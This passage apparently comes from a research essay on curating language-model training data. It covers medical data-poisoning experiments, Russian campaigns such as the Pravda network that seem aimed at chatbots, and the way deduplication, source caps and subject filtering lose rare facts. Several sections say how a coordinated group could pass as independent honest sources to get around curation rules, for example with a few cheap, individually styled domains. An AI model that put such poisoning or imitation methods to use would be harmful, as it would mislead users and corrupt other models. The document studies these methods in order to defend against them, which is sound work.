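Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied plainly false text. They replaced a small part of the Pile, an older open dataset, with invented medical misinformation and trained models on the result. In one test, they replaced a million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, and the model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. The altered models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those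 scores would not have noticed the problem.

Their defence checks whether claims are true, without looking for coordination among sources. Software extracts medical claims from a model's answers and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This would also work on a myth that thousands of people repeat independently, which deduplication and independence weights cannot counter. But medicine has unusually good reference databases. No such database lists the floods in a small town, and none could settle a border dispute in a way both sides would accept. A new and correct medical finding might also fail the check until someone added it to the graph.

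### State outlets and publishers who block crawlers

A campaign's share of the training data can grow without any effort if other publishers withdraw. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million articles from the FineWeb datasets by state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They used a public database, State Media Monitor, to label each outlet as controlled or editorially independent. The BBC counts as independent and Russia's RT as controlled. The labels describe who decides what an outlet publishes, not how accurate it is.

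Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. It jumped again from late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold because their publishers had blocked crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

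These percentages cover only a small part of the web, since state media supply 0.2–0.6% of the pages in English crawls.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share of the whole hardly changed. A cap on them would lower that share but would not bring back the independent reporting. Developers would need the publishers' permission to include it, for example through paid licences. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets need such income less and often leave their articles free to read.

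One weakness is that Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. In 2025 the database moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%. The figures also leave out private newspapers, which supply most of the news in many countries.

State media are far more prominent in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets. They also supply 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic ones, all from independent broadcasters. A cap on state media that didn't distinguish independent broadcasters from controlled outlets would remove much of the best text in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. State media supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, whereas Waight's search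 for state wording in CulturaX found about eight times that share. The two datasets differ, but the gap again suggests that a count of official domains misses most state wording.

Even state outlets can differ greatly in how much they publish. Li, Haider and colleagues compared English-language articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine, a ratio of 53 to 1. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics they identified contained statements only from the Russian side. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Both sets of outlets answer to a government, so a developer can't use the ratio or the presence of coordination to determine which description is right.

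### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign that may be aimed at language models is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network consists of about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government bodies.

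The evidence of intent is mostly circumstantial. The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so people are an unlikely audience for so much text. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to target chatbots and called the practice "LLM grooming", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

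There is more direct evidence for another Russian campaign. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The documents set out plans for sites that imitate Wikipedia and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with the stated goal of influencing search engines and chatbots. At least three of the Wikipedia imitations went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents establish intent but don't show that any model changed.

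Tests of chatbots have produced very different results.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (March 2025) | Ten chatbots, 15 false stories from the network | Chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time |
| Researchers in Manchester and Bern (October 2025) | Four chatbots, 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives | 5% of answers repeated disinformation; 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
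| Demos, a British think tank (July 2026) | Five models, 3,000 answers on claims by a Russian front group | About one in six supported the claims; 52% rebutted them |
| Global Disinformation Index (October 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, 128 answers each | About 70% repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The Manchester and Bern study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence of grooming and attributed many references to Kremlin-linked sites to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little or nothing. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose such subjects, so its 70% does not describe ordinary use. NewsGuard based its questions on stories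 that the network had already spread. Chatbots can do better when other sources have covered a story. In an informal check described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories and linked to fact-checkers.

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. The Global Disinformation Index says the two models it tested found the claims this way, and Demos, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), warns of false material placed on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. Curating training data can't prevent chatbots from finding false material through search. None of these tests compared a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them, so they can't show how much the network has influenced models through training.

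The choice of sources can also affect a model's answers during live search. Li, Haider and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to read before answering questions about 251 disputed territories. A model's answers varied more between languages when it read articles only from the country whose language the question was in than when it read articles from every country that claimed the territory. But the wider selection also led to the largest drops in accuracy, measured against Wikipedia.

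The Pravda network would be easier to limit in training data than the organisation behind claim A. It averages about 24,000 articles a year per site, so a cap of 100 pages per site would keep at most 15,000 of the 3.6 million, or 0.4%. Deduplication would also remove many of its republished articles, except where translation had changed the wording. But the original articles would remain on state outlets' own sites. And if the network is the only source for an invented story, even a few surviving pages make up all the text on that subject. In such a data void, limits on each source's share protect the model as little as they do against a trigger phrase. The model has no alternative account unless someone publishes an accurate one.

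### Blocking domains and dropping subjects

The Latvian company Tilde went further than other developers to filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they blocked a list of domains in every language, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They believe the sanctions required this. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the Russian data, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, using software that detects words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

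Their argument for the second step does not depend on any particular text being false. Since 2022, Russian law has punished public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, and a 2023 law restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Much of the Russian web agrees on these subjects because dissent is dangerous. In independence weighting terms, thousands of authors who write under the same threat have highly correlated errors, even if they never copied from one another. Neither deduplication nor copy detection would reveal the correlation.

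Dropping whole subjects removes text from sites that no blocklist includes, but it removes both sides of the argument. A Russian exile's essay against the war falls into the same cluster as an official speech in favour of it. In the running example, the method would delete claim B along with claim A. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. Historical writing unrelated to the war could also have been deleted, since history was one of the dropped subjects. The model has to rely mainly on text in other languages for these subjects.

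A developer with a collection of Russian state articles could try a narrower approach: reducing the weight of only those pages that share the articles' wording, as Waight's method would allow. This would spare most of what exiles and independent journalists write, but it would miss people who repeat the official view in their own words, which is the problem that led Tilde to remove whole subjects.

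Nobody has compared these options. Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a second model without the filter because it would have cost too much. They also did not test the finished model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. A cheaper experiment would be to train two small models, one with the deleted 5% and one without, and ask both about the war in Russian and in Latvian.

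## What these practices cost in rare knowledge

Dropping whole subjects, as Tilde did, deprives a model of knowledge. Milder practices, such as source caps and deduplication, can too, because they may remove one of the few pages that state a fact. How much is lost depends on how many times a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the people, places and things in a set of quiz questions. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) points out that such counts may overstate how often a fact appeared in training, because a document can mention a person without stating the fact.

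Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. With 1,000 exposures per fact, a model could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 100 exposures, it stored about half as much.

Later experiments mixed invented facts into ordinary web text. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 people into a billion-token training run, with 1 to 256 exposures per person. The 42.5-million-parameter model rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer. The share of facts it learned rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. In the cross-lingual study, a 360-million-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Its accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled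 off near 1,000.

An average web page gets 0.55 exposures in the main stage of Olmo 3, so the 12 pages that state claim B would supply about 6.6 exposures, usually too few for Lu and Zhang's small model to learn a fact. The 120 texts that remain for claim A after deduplication would supply 66, enough for that model to learn many such facts.

Larger models need fewer exposures to a topic to recall its literature. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how accurately 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the topic's frequency in the training data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families.

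How often a fact appears only partly determines whether a model learns and retains it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned 8% of the facts with one to ten mentions during training and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. The timing of exposures probably matters too. In an experiment described in *Facts in Stats* (2025), each exposure to an invented fact made the model slightly more likely to state it, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

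### Shares too small to learn from

A model can also fail to learn a fact despite many exposures, because the rest of the training text competes for the model's limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. Its accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until they made up about 30% of the training text, then rose. Longer training barely helped. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, the model had learned almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each one.

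This seems to contradict Lu and Zhang, whose smaller model learned most facts after 100 exposures. The difference may be that each person's biography was a smaller share of the training text in Gu and colleagues' experiment. When biographies made up 20% of that text, each person's biography made up about 0.00006%. Lu and Zhang's training run was much shorter, so 100 exposures to a person made up about ten times that share.

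Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the model's average prediction error in proportion to how often the fact occurs. Storing one more bit about general web text also reduces the error, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. Training favours whichever reduces the error more. A fact therefore gets no space until its frequency exceeds a threshold

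*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1)

where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the error on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and the team measured 1.15. By the measured figure, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of published models, using visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often facts occur online.

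If the developer also trains the larger model on ten times as much text, the number of exposures at the threshold falls by only about 30%. That is fairly close to the result of the backdoor experiments, where the number of poisoned documents stayed constant, although a model may not learn a fact the same way it learns a trigger.

### Lost documents and lost exposures

If a developer deletes nine of ten copies of a document, the model may fail to learn a fact stated only in that document, but the developer can easily correct this by repeating the surviving copy. Deleting every copy may also keep the model from learning the fact, and no later change to the mixture can restore it.

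Deduplication is meant to cause only the second kind of loss, and it can even increase a model's exposure to rare facts. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to reduce a dataset from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and trained each model on 295 billion tokens. With that much training, a page with no duplicates would be seen 0.05 times on average before deduplication and 0.29 times afterwards, because copies of other pages take up less of the dataset.

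The same team's next step shows how deduplication can delete a fact's only document. Their software splits pages into passages and replaces every number with a placeholder before looking for repeats. It then decides how many copies to keep of a passage with *C* copies and *L* characters, up to a length of 512:

*T* = 1 + (*C* × 0.97^(*C*−1) − 1) × (1 − *L*/512), rounded up

Suppose the local archive has a page for each of 80 floods, and each page reports the date and water level in the same 150-character sentence. The software treats all 80 sentences as copies because they differ only in their numbers. The formula allows 6 copies, so the software removes the other 74, along with the dates and water levels they record. The rule suits most repeated passages, which are menus, notices and advertisements, but it loses information when passages differ only in numbers that matter.

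### Where caps remove specialist text

Caps delete documents whether or not another copy exists. In the running example, a cap of two pages per domain removed five of the seven archive pages that state claim B. By the Olmo 3 average, this reduces exposures to the claim from 6.6 to 3.9.

Specialist knowledge is often on large sites, in pages that general crawlers do not reach. *Data Scout*, a paper from IBM, ran 4,816 web searches on 405 mathematical subtopics and sampled pages from the hosts it found. It then crawled the hosts where at least 10% of the sampled pages passed a classifier for good mathematical text. Of 1,000 crawled addresses checked against Common Crawl, 63.2% were missing. Of the 1,000, 59.9% were missing pages on hosts Common Crawl had already recorded, and 3.3% were on hosts it had never recorded. Common Crawl had 2.5 million addresses for Carnegie Mellon's computer science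 host alone.

Crawling more new sites would therefore recover few of these pages, and a tight limit per site would exclude more of them. Over 30% of the first 2,000 pages from a host passed the classifier, and about 15% still passed after the 20,000th. A developer who took only the first 2,000 pages from a host with 40,000 would keep roughly 700 good pages and lose at least 3,000 from the second half of the crawl alone.

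The missing pages were also useful. Further training on 1.9 billion tokens from the crawl raised a small Llama model's score on school mathematics problems from 25.6% to 28.7%. The same amount of text from FineMath, an established mathematics dataset, raised it to 28.8%.

The German university data in RefinedGAW are similarly concentrated. Ten web domains supply 36% of the tokens from web pages, so capping each domain at 1% of the original total would remove at least 26% of all web-page tokens. Much of the removed text may be hard to replace. Idahl and colleagues searched three other large German datasets and found no near-duplicates for 88% of RefinedGAW's German documents, although those datasets may contain some of the same facts in different words.

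A cap can do even more harm in a language with little text. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in FineWeb2. Limiting them to 1% of the number of pages from other sources would remove about 17% of all the Uyghur pages. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute 58.5% of the state-media pages to controlled outlets, so a cap on those outlets alone could still remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. Such a cap would limit a government's influence, but it would also remove weather reports, recipes and place names that few other Uyghur pages contain.

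### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how per-website caps affect a model's knowledge of rare facts. The closest evidence on deduplication comes from Wang and colleagues at Tencent, who tested their models on two sets of factual questions.

| Treatment of the training data | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.9% | 78.8% |
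| MinHash on whole documents | 27.7% | 77.9% |
| MinHash, then one copy kept of each repeated passage | 24.3% | 77.4% |
| MinHash, then the number of copies set by the formula | 28.1% | 78.9% |

Keeping one copy of each passage gave the lowest score on both tests, although it improved the score on school mathematics. This fits the idea that a few extra exposures help a model learn facts. But the differences are small, and the team did not separate questions by how many documents contained the answer. Most trivia questions concern facts that appear on many pages.

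The effect may also differ between languages. Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication helped some languages in FineWeb2 much more than others, with no clear relation to how much text a language had.

An experiment with Pashto comes closer to testing caps because it removed whole sources one at a time. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports that PDF books made up 0.6% of the documents but were the only source of 35% of the distinct word forms. Some of these forms may be scanning errors. Still, the books average 5,330 words each, so a limit on tokens per source could remove a lot of vocabulary while barely changing the number of documents.

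Overall prediction error, which developers call loss, is a poor measure of whether a model knows rare facts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters reached its lowest loss on unfiltered Common Crawl text. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of that text. This suggests that filters discard useful text, but it does not show which facts disappear. Lu and Zhang found that, on web text, a cheaper training method using 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss by only about 2% compared with ordinary training, but the model needed 52% more exposures to learn the same facts. A curation rule could likewise make facts harder to learn while barely changing the loss.

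To test directly how these practices affect rare knowledge, a developer could insert invented facts into web text, with each fact stated by between one and 100 sites of different sizes. The developer would then train three models, one on all the text, one on the text after deduplication and one on the text after a source cap, and ask each model about the facts. The results should distinguish the effect of removing every document that states a fact from the effect of removing only some of them.

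### When a campaign and a rare truth look alike

Better tests could show how to lose fewer rare facts, but they might not make it possible to keep those facts and exclude every campaign. The argument for this limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer who curates training data sees only the texts and the records of their origin.
2. A patient coordinated group can make its texts and records look like those of *k* unrelated honest sources.
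3. A rule that receives the same evidence about two sets of pages gives them the same weight.
4. Therefore, a rule that admits any fact stated by *k* unrelated sources also admits the group's claim.

The third premise is hard to dispute. If the imitation is perfect, even a rule that uses chance must admit both sets with the same probability. If it is imperfect, let δ be the most that the probability of any result, on any test of the evidence, differs between the two sets. The rule's chances of admitting them then differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, a rule that admits 95% of honest sets must admit at least 85% of the imitations.

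The second premise is empirical. The organisation in the running example could replace its 60 sites with six, which would have 12 individually written pages in total. Six domains cost about $60 a year. A writing tool could give each site its own style and fill it with accurate text on other subjects.

Detectors that judge only the text may offer little protection. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that a fake-news detector's performance fell almost to chance when its developers tested it on a different dataset. That dataset contained short claims instead of whole articles, which may explain part of the drop. But a detector can also score well by learning to recognise the publishers in its training data, which would not help with a publisher it has never seen.

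One objection is that imitation takes money and time. A group imitating 1,000 unrelated sites must pay about $10,000 a year for domains and give each site a plausible history. It can't add its pages to old crawls, though it can buy expired domains or wait. The cost rises with *k*, so it protects widely reported facts much better than rare ones. A rule strict enough to make imitation expensive would exclude claim B, which appears on only six sites.

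Another objection is that the first premise is too narrow, since a developer can also consult registration records, old links, library catalogues and paper archives. This is a good objection for any particular site. A developer could ask the local archive for the flood register, which is much harder to forge than a web page. But checking millions of small domains this way is impractical, and many of them belong to honest people who have no outside records to show. The developer can investigate a few sources thoroughly, or apply a rule that takes little effort to all of them and accept some mistakes.

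The argument also proves less than it may seem to. A rule that forces the organisation to imitate six small sites cuts its claim from 600 pages to 12, the same number as claim B, which is a large improvement on 50 to 1. The rule is much less useful where nobody else has written on the subject.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A mathematical conjecture makes a related point about the number of poisoned examples that any training method can withstand. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a model that sorts inputs into classes, and one particular input whose correct class it should learn. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any method can learn to classify that input reliably. The conjecture is that, for a training set of *N* examples, an attacker can reduce any method to guessing on that input by adding or removing a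 number of examples on the order of

*N* / *n*

The attacker knows what clean data look like. "On the order of" means the true number may differ by a constant factor. Intuitively, if *N*/*n* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* examples contains about one poisoned example, so even the smallest useful sample is no longer clean.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this for several simple kinds of task. The task closest to learning rare facts is pure memorisation, in which there are *m* different inputs and knowing the class of one does not help predict the class of another. A method needs on the order of *m* random examples before the relevant input is likely to appear, so *n* is about *m*. A set of *N* examples contains that input about *N*/*m* times, and an attacker who changes those few examples controls the answer.

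The documents in the main Olmo 3 mixture can serve as such examples for a rough comparison. If 12 of its 3.87 billion documents state claim B, that is one in about 320 million, and *N*/*n* is about 12. An attacker would then need roughly as many documents as the honest sources wrote. Overturning a fact stated on 12,000 pages would take about a thousand times as many poisoned documents.

Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, or for language models. The proved cases also don't consider records of where documents came from. A developer who can reliably tell that 500 documents come from one organisation has information that the methods in the theorem lack, and may be able to withstand more than *N*/*n* poisoned documents.

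The conjecture also suggests that rare knowledge and resistance to poisoning do not always conflict. If a method can learn from fewer clean examples, *n* falls and the number of poisoned examples it could tolerate rises. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this with Deep Partition Aggregation, in which separate models vote. Giving each model more varied versions of its training images doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand on one image dataset and tripled it on another, with no loss of accuracy.

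### Exemptions and repetition

A developer could exempt vetted archives from a cap. With a cap of two pages per domain, this would bring claim B back up from 7 pages to 12, though claim A would still have 120. If the developer also knew that one organisation owned the sites carrying claim A, and capped pages at two per owner instead, claim A would fall to 2 pages while claim B kept its 12.

Someone has to choose the archives, and well-known institutions are easier to check than a volunteer's site. The method in *Data Scout* could help find candidates, since it sampled 10,000 hosts and admitted 1,146. But its test measures whether a site covers a subject, so the organisation could pass it with accurate pages about local history. The exemption should also apply to dated copies of the archive's pages, so that a later buyer of the domain does not inherit it.

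Repeating the surviving pages restores exposures but cannot restore deleted facts. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs to find out how far repetition helps. When all the training text is scarce, earlier work found little loss from up to about four repetitions. If scarce text is mixed with plenty of fresh text, the best number can reach 15–20. The number of repetitions is

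*r* = *hD* / *U*

where *h* is the mixture weight of the scarce text, *D* the number of tokens in the training run and *U* the number of different scarce tokens. A model with 539 million parameters, trained on about 54 billion tokens, did best when German text had a weight of 1.9%. This repeated 50 million German tokens about 20 times.

If each page were repeated 15 times, the 12 pages for claim B would supply 180 exposures, and the seven left by the cap would supply 105. Either number might be enough for a small model to learn the claim. But the developer would have to repeat those pages without repeating the organisation's, which again requires knowing which sources to trust. Repetition also works less well than keeping more text. When Sedova and colleagues selected documents by quality, training on a larger set with slightly lower scores eventually gave better results than repeating the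 top 1% many times.

Another remedy Gu and colleagues tested was to discard some of the specialist text at random and repeat the rest more often. In one experiment with 1.28 million invented biographies, a model learned almost nothing from them when all were included, but keeping only half raised its accuracy over the whole set to 37%. This may suit a developer who wants a model to learn as many facts as possible, but it is a bad way to preserve any particular fact.

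### Rephrasing and retrieval

Rephrasing a page exposes the model to the same facts again without repeating the same words. Gu and colleagues added very short versions of Wikipedia biographies, containing only a name, birth date and occupation. The model learned four times as many facts when the short versions had 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, and 20 times as many when they had 30%. This is partly because the short versions can state each fact more times in the same amount of text.

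Varied wording also helps a model use what it has learned. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave roughly correct answers but scored lower under strict grading. Models trained on varied examples did better on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another.

Rephrasing does not filter out false claims, and it preserved most of the claims in the experiment with campaign comments. The rephrasing tool may also change a date or a water level by mistake. If the developer generates ten versions of one page, provenance records should link them all to that page so that they are not mistaken for ten separate sources.

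With retrieval, a model doesn't need to see a fact many times in training. The developer keeps rare documents in a searchable collection, and the model reads the relevant ones when someone asks a question. A single page can then be enough, and an archive can correct it without the model being retrained. This is probably the best way to keep facts that appear on only one or two pages, if the search finds the right page.

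However, retrieval moves the problem of coordinated sources to the search results. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models tended to choose statements from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating a statement from a less credible source could reverse that preference. If the search returns 20 of the organisation's pages and one from the archive, the model's answer may follow the majority. Deduplication and independence weights are therefore useful here too, and they are easier to apply because the software only has to compare the few pages it retrieved.

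*The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that every model tested made errors in more than 35% of cases when told to disregard untrustworthy text, and that most repeated the text almost every time. Newer models may do better, so a developer would need to repeat the test on them.

### Showing the model each text's source

A developer can also keep doubtful pages and label them, so the model can learn which sources to trust. One method puts each page's web address before its text during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced a version that leaves out the addresses for the last 10% of training, so the finished model also works without them.

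The main measured benefit is faster learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for topic or quality alone had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels, such as a quality score, can help if they are fine-grained enough. These results come from general benchmarks and do not show that a model believes reliable websites more.

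Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested that question more directly. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions stating which string stood for which person, along with questions and answers about the strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with another tag never did.
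2. The model saw new definitions with both tags, but no questions or answers about the new strings.

When the team then asked about the new strings, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage how much to take from each source in the second. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, definitions with a new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one, which the team could not explain. The team used only artificial data, so it is unclear how well the method would work on web data.

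When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model also relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true ones with the usually unreliable tag. This should worry developers, because an organisation willing to wait could earn trust by publishing many accurate pages and then use that trust to promote claim A. Five of the six sites that state claim B have only one page on the subject, and may have too little other text for the model to learn that they are reliable.

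A warning label may not stop a model from learning a false claim either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on invented documents that were explicitly labelled as false. The models could recognise the warning when asked, but the training still changed what they treated as true. The warnings weakened the effect only for the most implausible claims. Labelling the organisation's pages as unreliable would keep any accurate records in them, but might leave much of claim A's influence in place.
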